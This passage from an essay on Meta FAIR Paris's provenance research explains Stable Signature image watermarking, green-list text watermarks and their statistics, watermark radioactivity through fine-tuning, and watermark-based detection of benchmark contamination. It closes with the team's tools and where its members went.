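In the second stage, the provider fixes one message $m$, the signature, and fine-tunes the decoder. An image goes through the encoder to give a grid $z$. The new decoder $\mathcal{D}_m$ draws a picture from $z$, and the extractor returns 48 numbers $m'_i$, whose signs are the bits it reads. The loss is

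$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{48}\left[m_i\log\sigma(m'_i) + (1-m_i)\log(1-\sigma(m'_i))\right] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}$$

where $\sigma$ turns each number into a probability between 0 and 1. The sum is small when the extractor reads the signature correctly and with confidence. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}$ measures how different the picture looks from the one the original decoder would draw from the same $z$. The 2023 paper gives a default $\lambda$ of 2.0 and the thesis gives 0.2. The smaller value fits the reported image quality much better.

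Fine-tuning the decoder takes 100 steps, fewer than 500 images and one minute on a single GPU. A provider could therefore give each of 1,000 customers a decoder with its own signature in about 17 GPU-hours. Earlier methods added the mark during the generator's original training, which cost around $600,000 for Stable Diffusion.

The marked pictures have a PSNR of about 30 dB relative to the original generator's, a difference of roughly 8 levels on the 0-to-255 scale. That is a lot for a watermark, but nobody outside the provider has the unmarked version to compare, and the decoder learned to put the changes in textured areas. A standard measure of the realism of generated images hardly changed.

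### How many bits must match

Editing will flip some bits, so the detector cannot insist on a perfect match. It counts how many of the 48 extracted bits agree with the signature and flags the image if the count $M$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. If the image is unmarked and each bit agrees with probability one half, independently of the others, then

$$P(M \ge \tau) = \frac{1}{2^{48}}\sum_{j=\tau}^{48}\binom{48}{j}$$

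There are about $2.8\times10^{14}$ possible messages. Of these, 87,825,941 differ from the signature in at most 7 places, so an unmarked image matches at least 41 bits with probability $3.1\times10^{-7}$, or about 3 in 10 million. Allowing an eighth error adds another 377 million messages and raises the probability to 1.7 in a million. A false positive rate below one in a million therefore needs a threshold of 41. (The 2023 paper prints the formula for $M > \tau$ although its detector uses $M \ge \tau$; the thesis corrects this.)

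To find out which of $N$ users generated an image, the provider has to compare it with $N$ signatures, and each comparison is another chance of a false match. If a single comparison has false positive rate $p$, the overall rate is

$$1-(1-p)^N \approx Np$$

With 1,000 users, a threshold of 41 would wrongly flag about 3 unmarked images in 10,000. Getting back below one in a million takes 44 matching bits, or 46 with 100,000 users, which leaves room for only two errors. Distinguishing more users therefore means missing more edited images. Fernandez and colleagues fine-tuned 1,000 decoders and added unused signatures to simulate more users. They never accused the wrong user. With 100,000 users, they identified the right one from 98% of unedited images but only 40% of images that had been cropped, brightened and compressed.

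Customers might also merge their decoders to hide who they are. Fernandez and his co-authors found that the merged decoder keeps the bits on which two signatures agree and produces random bits where they differ. Two random signatures agree on about 24 of 48 bits, and the random bits match each signature in about 12 more places. The total of 36 is well short of the 44 needed, so the simple test would miss both customers. The paper recommends codes designed for this behaviour, which come from traitor tracing, Furon's other field.

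The formula for the false positive rate assumes that unmarked images give random bits. Drawing the signature at random, like drawing a random carrier, makes the formula correct for any one image, but the provider then uses the same signature on millions of images. If the extractor tends to read similar bits from all ordinary photographs, an unlucky signature could cause many false alarms. The raw extractor had this fault, with one bit coming out as 1 for 95% of unmarked images. A linear correction called whitening, which removes averages and correlations, reduced the worst case to 68%, still above the 50% expected of a random bit. Even so, the false positive rates measured on 1.4 million ordinary photographs with ten signatures closely followed the formula.

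### Robustness and removal

The table shows the share of bits that the extractor read correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The "combined" edit is a crop to half the image, a brightness change and JPEG compression. All the methods except Stable Signature add the mark after generation, and Stable Diffusion came with DCT-DWT.

| Method | No edit | Crop to 10% | Brightness doubled | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
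| Stable Signature | 99% | 95% | 97% | 92% |
| HiDDeN | 99% | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| Self-supervised watermark | 100% | 73% | 93% | 66% |
| DCT-DWT | 86% | 52% | 51% | 51% |

HiDDeN did slightly better than Stable Signature, but without whitening, its bits are too correlated for the formula to give a reliable false positive rate. Building the mark into the generator therefore did not make the mark more robust, but it left the user no separate marking step to skip.

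Stable Signature detected 99% of unedited images, 84% after the severe crop and 65% after the combined edit, at a false positive rate of one in a billion. The best passive detector that Fernandez and his colleagues knew of, which looks for traces that generators leave by accident, detected half of generated images while wrongly flagging about one real image in 100.

These figures concern ordinary editing. Someone trying to remove the mark has more effective options, particularly with access to the generator's weights, because further training can weaken the watermarking that fine-tuning added. In 2023 Fernandez and colleagues tried this and reported that image quality declined before the mark weakened. Fernandez acknowledges in a footnote to his thesis that Hu and colleagues showed in 2024 that more sophisticated training could remove the mark with little loss of quality.

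Fernandez answers in the thesis that watermarking exists to "keep honest people honest". It cannot stop a state or a criminal organisation that trains its own generator, but it can deter the great majority of people if removal takes deliberate effort. This defence is reasonable for a company that runs a generator on its own servers, but weaker for open models, since one skilled person can remove the mark and publish the result for everyone else. Yet Stable Signature has its clearest advantage with open models. For private models, Fernandez recommends marking pictures after generation, because one marking program can serve every model and engineers need not recheck the quality of each altered generator. Stable Signature is therefore best suited to models that a provider licenses to known customers, or to open releases whose users mostly will not bother to remove the mark.

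Newer methods make different compromises. Tree-Ring, from 2023, alters the generation process so that the mark affects the picture's content instead of faintly changing its pixels. Such marks may survive heavier processing, but as of the thesis nobody had built one into a model's weights, so a user running an open model could leave it out. AquaLoRA, from 2024, aims to protect customised versions of Stable Diffusion from users who have full access to their weights. *CSGuard* (2026), which cites both AquaLoRA and Stable Signature, concerns forgery, in which someone puts a provider's mark on a picture that the provider's model did not make. Fernandez and his co-authors had warned in 2023 that anyone who obtained the extractor could forge Stable Signature's marks. They advised providers to keep the extractor private, but outsiders must then trust the provider's detection results.

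## 2023 to 2026: text, speech and where the members went

Jégou left Meta in 2023 for Kyutai, a non-profit laboratory that launched in Paris on 17 November with nearly €300 million, most of it from the telecoms group iliad and the shipping company CMA CGM. He was one of six researchers in the launch team. Kyutai's announcement lists data protection among his interests, alongside compression and indexing.

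Jégou was back at Meta by February 2025, when *Inference-time sparse attention with asymmetric indexing* (Mazaré, Szilvasy and colleagues, 2025) listed his affiliation as FAIR. The paper, whose last author is Douze, applies indexing, the group's old subject, to language models. A language model keeps a vector for every piece of text it has processed and compares each new query with all of them. The paper's method sorts these vectors into buckets, as an image index does, and typically reads a twentieth of the memory. Jégou also appears under Meta in *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), on self-supervised image features, and in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues, 2026). In May 2026 he and Douze were at Meta FAIR as co-authors of *Self-Pruned Key-Value Attention* (Szilvasy, Faysse and colleagues, 2026), in which a language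 model learns which of its stored vectors to keep.

None of these papers is about provenance, and Jégou is not an author of the provenance papers described below. The most important of those provenance papers acknowledges comments from him and Sablayrolles.

### Watermarking text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random. In 2023 Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed hiding a mark in that draw. A program combines a secret key with the last few tokens, called the window, and uses the result to pick a pseudo-random "green list" containing a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary. It then adds a constant $\delta$ to the score of every green token. If the green tokens had a combined probability $g$ before, they now have

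$$g' = \frac{g\,e^{\delta}}{g\,e^{\delta} + 1 - g}$$

With $\delta = 3$, the combined probability of the green tokens rises from 25% to 87%. If the model gives a 99% probability to a token that is not green, the green tokens rise only from 1% to 17%, so the text mostly stays sensible where there is one right continuation. Such passages are common in computer code, and they carry little of the watermark.

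Anyone with the key can recompute the green lists and count the green tokens. In unmarked text each token is green with probability $\gamma$, so the count $S$ among $T$ tokens should follow the binomial distribution:

$$P(S \ge s) = \sum_{j=s}^{T}\binom{T}{j}\gamma^j(1-\gamma)^{T-j} = I_\gamma(s,\ T-s+1)$$

This is the same incomplete beta function as in the cosine test. Early detectors approximated it with a bell curve, which is accurate near the middle of the distribution but poor in the tail. For 256 tokens and $\gamma = 0.25$, the bell curve puts the threshold for a false positive rate of one in a million at 97 green tokens. The exact probability of getting at least 97 is 3.5 in a million, so the threshold should be 99.

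Earlier researchers had checked their false positive rates on only about 500 unmarked texts, too few to reveal the problem. In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues tested 100,000 Wikipedia passages with ten keys each. The bell-curve tests produced far more false positives than they should have. Exact tests reduced the excess but did not eliminate it, because real text repeats itself. If a line break after two line breaks is green, a page with a long run of line breaks scores a point for each one. One unmarked article about a genus of insects had a p-value of $10^{-21}$ for this reason.

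*Three Bricks* fixes this by scoring each combination of window and token only once per text. The measured false positive rates then matched the theory, except for watermarks that use no window, where they were still slightly too high. For a teacher checking essays, accurate p-values matter more than a gain in sensitivity, since a wrong one could lead to a false accusation of cheating.

The paper also gives an exact test for a rival watermark by Scott Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner. Their method draws a secret random number $r$ between 0 and 1 for each token and favours tokens with a high $r$, while keeping the probabilities the same on average over all keys. The detector adds up $-\ln(1-r)$ over the text, and in unmarked text the total has the same distribution as in Fisher's method for combining p-values. On six standard tests of a 7-billion-parameter model, this watermark left the average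 score at about 20.5, while the green-list watermark lowered it to 19.1.

### How the mark passes to another model

Companies often train a language model on text written by another model, which is cheaper than paying people to write it. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues asked whether a watermark in that text would show up in the new model. Tom Sander was a doctoral student at FAIR and the École polytechnique, and the other authors were Alain Durmus, Douze and Furon. They took the term radioactivity from Sablayrolles's work on images, in which the owner adds a mark specifically to detect whether a model was trained on them. The text in the 2024 study already carries a watermark, added so that people can recognise it as machine-written.

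Training teaches a model to predict the next token in its training text. Suppose "nice" is green after "weather is". The watermarked text then contains "the weather is nice" more often than it otherwise would, and a new model trained on it learns to give "nice" a higher probability there. The model doesn't learn to prefer green tokens in general, since "nice" may not be green after another pair of words. The bias exists only for windows that occurred in the training text, so running the ordinary detector on the new model's output gives a very weak signal.

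Sander and his co-authors therefore recreate the right windows. In their "reading mode", the owner of the watermark feeds watermarked text to the suspect model. At every position, the owner takes the model's most likely next token and checks whether it is green for the window in the text. This yields hundreds of thousands of predictions, enough to reveal a tiny bias. With 225,000 predictions and a quarter of the vocabulary green, a green share of about 25.4% instead of 25% gives a p-value of $10^{-5}$.

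Reading mode can also cause false alarms. If a passage says "The weather is nice. The weather is", almost any model will predict "nice", because it can copy the earlier sentence. If "nice" is green, the test would count this as evidence of training on watermarked text, even for a model that never saw any. The test must therefore skip any window that already appeared in the model's context, and score each combination only once. When the owner can only prompt the model and score its answers, the test skips windows that occur in the prompt.

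The second rule was essential. With only the rule from *Three Bricks*, answers from a model trained on no watermarked text had an average p-value below $10^{-30}$. With both rules, the average was 0.42 for answers and 0.46 in reading mode; a perfect test would average 0.5. Sander and colleagues suggest that the small remaining bias comes from shorter sequences of tokens that still repeat.

### The result with 5% watermarked text

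For the main experiment, a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters generated 100,000 watermarked pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens. The watermark used a two-token window, $\gamma = 0.25$ and $\delta = 3$. The researchers mixed these pairs with unmarked ones in various proportions and fine-tuned a Llama 1 model of the same size on each mixture for three passes. The results depend on what the watermark's owner can see.

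| What the owner knows about the training text | Can read the model's predictions for any text | Can only prompt the model |
|---|---|---|
| Has a record of the watermarked text used | $p < 10^{-30}$ with 1% watermarked | $p < 10^{-10}$ with 1% watermarked |
| Has no such record | $p < 10^{-5}$ with 5% watermarked | $p < 10^{-5}$ needs at least 10% watermarked |

The lower row is more realistic, since a company that copies another's model is unlikely to use an account in its own name. Membership inference does not help in that case, because the investigator needs the exact texts to test. The owner of a watermark can instead write new text with the same key and expect many of the same short windows to appear in it.

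The 5% figure applies to this setup, and the researchers say it will not be enough in every case. They fine-tuned only one model for each mixture. The p-values are averaged on a log scale over ten batches of test text, and individual results varied. When one in a thousand of the watermarked texts examined had been in the training set, the average was $10^{-5.8}$ with a standard deviation of 1.8 in the exponent, so some tests would give p-values above $10^{-5}$.

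Choices by either side change the result. A learning rate ten times higher nearly doubled the p-value's exponent, because the model fitted its training text more closely. A longer window weakened the trace. With all of the training text watermarked and 30,000 tokens of answers scored, the p-value was $10^{-43.7}$ for a one-token window, $10^{-10.2}$ for two tokens and only $10^{-1.4}$ for four. Language also matters, because text in one language shares few windows with text in another.

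A developer who wants to hide the trace can fine-tune the model again on text written by people. In a test with 10% watermarked data, this raised the p-value from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$, which is still strong evidence. The researchers tested only one extra round of training, and they did not test rewriting the watermarked text first.

### Catching models that have seen the test

The same method can show whether a language model has trained on the questions later used to grade it. In *Déjà Vu*, Sablayrolles had looked for the same problem on ImageNet with a passive test, which needed a comparison set that nobody had trained on. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) used a watermark instead of a comparison set. Before publishing a benchmark, its maker has a language model rephrase every question with a green-list watermark, using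 a separate key for each benchmark.

To test this, they trained models with 1 billion parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens. In some runs they replaced 4, 8 or 16 of the 10,000 training steps with steps on three watermarked multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the p-value, with the accuracy gain in percentage points in brackets.

| Contaminated steps | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU (5,000 questions) |
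|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 4 | $10^{-3.0}$ (+4.3) | $10^{-1.2}$ (+3.1) | $10^{-5.7}$ (+5.1) |
| 8 | $10^{-5.5}$ (+9.5) | $10^{-4.5}$ (+9.9) | $<10^{-12}$ (+10.2) |
| 16 | $<10^{-12}$ (+18.2) | $<10^{-12}$ (+24.9) | $<10^{-12}$ (+23.5) |

A 10-point gain was easy to detect on all three benchmarks, but a 3-point gain on ARC-Challenge, the shortest, was not. Smaller models needed more contaminated steps to gain as much, but the same gain gave about the same p-value. For a 6-point gain on MMLU, it was roughly $10^{-5}$ whether the model had 135 million parameters or a billion. The test therefore tracks how much the score is inflated.

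The paper wrongly describes the p-value as an upper bound on the probability that the model is not contaminated. That probability also depends on how common contamination is.

These results used a strong watermark, with $\delta = 4$. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) tried $\delta = 2$ with each question repeated four times in 2 billion tokens, and reported that its own method detected the contamination but the radioactivity test did not. Although this comparison comes from a competitor, it fits the finding by Sander and colleagues that weaker marks are harder to detect. Sander and colleagues also tried a $\delta$ above 4, but it broke the text generation. Some questions lost coherence when rephrased, including a physics problem that a model with 8 billion parameters failed to rephrase but one with 70 billion rephrased successfully. The test also loses power if the suspect model splits text into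 different tokens. Someone cheating could evade it by rephrasing the questions again or training only on the answers. The method is mainly for accidental contamination, which may well be more common, since benchmark questions circulate widely on the web.

### The Seal tools and the obstacles to using them

Meta has released several of the group's watermarking programs under the name Meta Seal. AudioSeal, from 2024, marks speech. Its detector gives the probability that each moment of a recording is marked, so it can locate a cloned sentence inside a genuine interview. Fernandez and Furon developed it with Robin San Roman and others, including Alexandre Défossez, who had joined Kyutai at the same time as Jégou. TextSeal marks text. Pixel Seal, from December 2025, marks images after they are created. *What We Need From Watermarking Research to Scale Image Provenance* (Fernandez, 2026) gives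 an example in which Pixel Seal hides 256 bits at a target PSNR of about 48 dB, which typically changes pixel values by one level on the 0-to-255 scale. If unmarked images yield random bits, a detector could tolerate errors in about a third of the 256 bits and still keep the false positive rate below one in a million. Stable Signature's 48 bits allowed for seven errors.

That talk, at the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, was mostly about why good methods go unused. According to Fernandez, companies almost always mark images after generation, although marks made during generation are harder for an attacker to remove. His example was Tree-Ring. Its detector has to run the generation process backwards, which takes about 10 seconds per image. At that speed, checking 100 million images a day would take about 11,600 processors running around the clock. When the company updates its generator,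 the detector must check for both versions, which doubles the work. The engineers who build generators also dislike other teams changing how they work. And Meta needs a way to mark real pictures anyway, because it sells devices that take photographs.

Fernandez asked researchers for watermarking programs that companies can replace without replacing the detector. He also wanted one detector to work with both a small program on a camera and a large one in a data centre. Academic papers usually compare watermarks by visibility, capacity and robustness, and a method could score best on all three without meeting either request.

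Fernandez had no solution for who should hold the detector. Companies keep theirs private to protect the marks, but a platform can recognise pictures from another company's generator only if the two companies share something. The public can check a picture only through a service that somebody runs and protects. An online service is harder to attack but still not safe, because attackers can learn from its answers. Fernandez questioned whether an open-source detector was possible.

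### Where the members went

Sablayrolles and Pierre Stock were Sander's first advisers at Meta. Sablayrolles then left for Mistral AI, a Paris company that develops language models. Guillaume Lample, a co-founder of Mistral, had worked with Sablayrolles on the 2019 memory model. Chuan Guo and Durmus took over as Sander's advisers. Meta hired Sander as a research scientist in September 2025, and Sander defended a thesis on data tracing in February 2026.

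Fernandez became a research scientist at FAIR in 2024. In a CV from early 2026, he reports helping to build a watermarking team that grew from zero to eight people in a year. He says Meta uses the team's research and models in products including Facebook videos, the Instagram feed and its image and video generators, and that automating copy detection on Instagram saves $1.4 million a year. Jégou worked on copy detection in the 2000s, so the saving draws on the group's oldest research as much as its newest. Fernandez says he was also a technical adviser on the European Union's code of practice for labelling AI-generated content, but his account doesn't show how much of the code reflects his advice.

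Douze was still at FAIR in May 2026. When the radioactivity paper appeared in 2024, Furon was at Inria Rennes with funding from the French research agency and the defence innovation agency.

Two of the three doctoral students who worked on provenance stayed at Meta and one left. By contrast, Asterès found in April 2025 that 26 of the 42 people who had completed doctorates at FAIR Paris were working outside Meta. Among the laboratory's researchers and engineers, 9 of 59 had left. The most common destinations were Mistral AI, with nine former members, and Google DeepMind's Paris office, with six.

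The Meta-funded study presents the departures as a benefit to the Paris technology sector. Asterès compiled the counts from public profiles, mainly on LinkedIn. They show where people were at one moment, so anyone who left and came back, as Jégou did, counts as having stayed. Three students are too few for a meaningful comparison.

Robert Fergus returned from Google DeepMind in 2025 to replace Joelle Pineau as head of FAIR, as Digital Watch reported in *Meta brings back Robert Fergus to lead AI lab*. That October, Meta cut 600 jobs from its AI division, with deep cuts at FAIR, according to a press report quoted in the newsletter *Départ de Yann LeCun, frustrations de la nouvelle équipe*. A month later, FAIR's founder, Yann LeCun, told staff he would leave at the end of the year, Bloomberg reported in *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). FAIR is now part of a larger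 division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

The watermarking work continued after the cuts. Pixel Seal came out two months later, and Fernandez gave his 2026 talk as a member of FAIR. The laboratory was still recruiting in Paris in August 2026. The advertised job, in Meta's *Research Scientist, FAIR SGT* (2026), was to work on language models for "both product and frontier model efforts".
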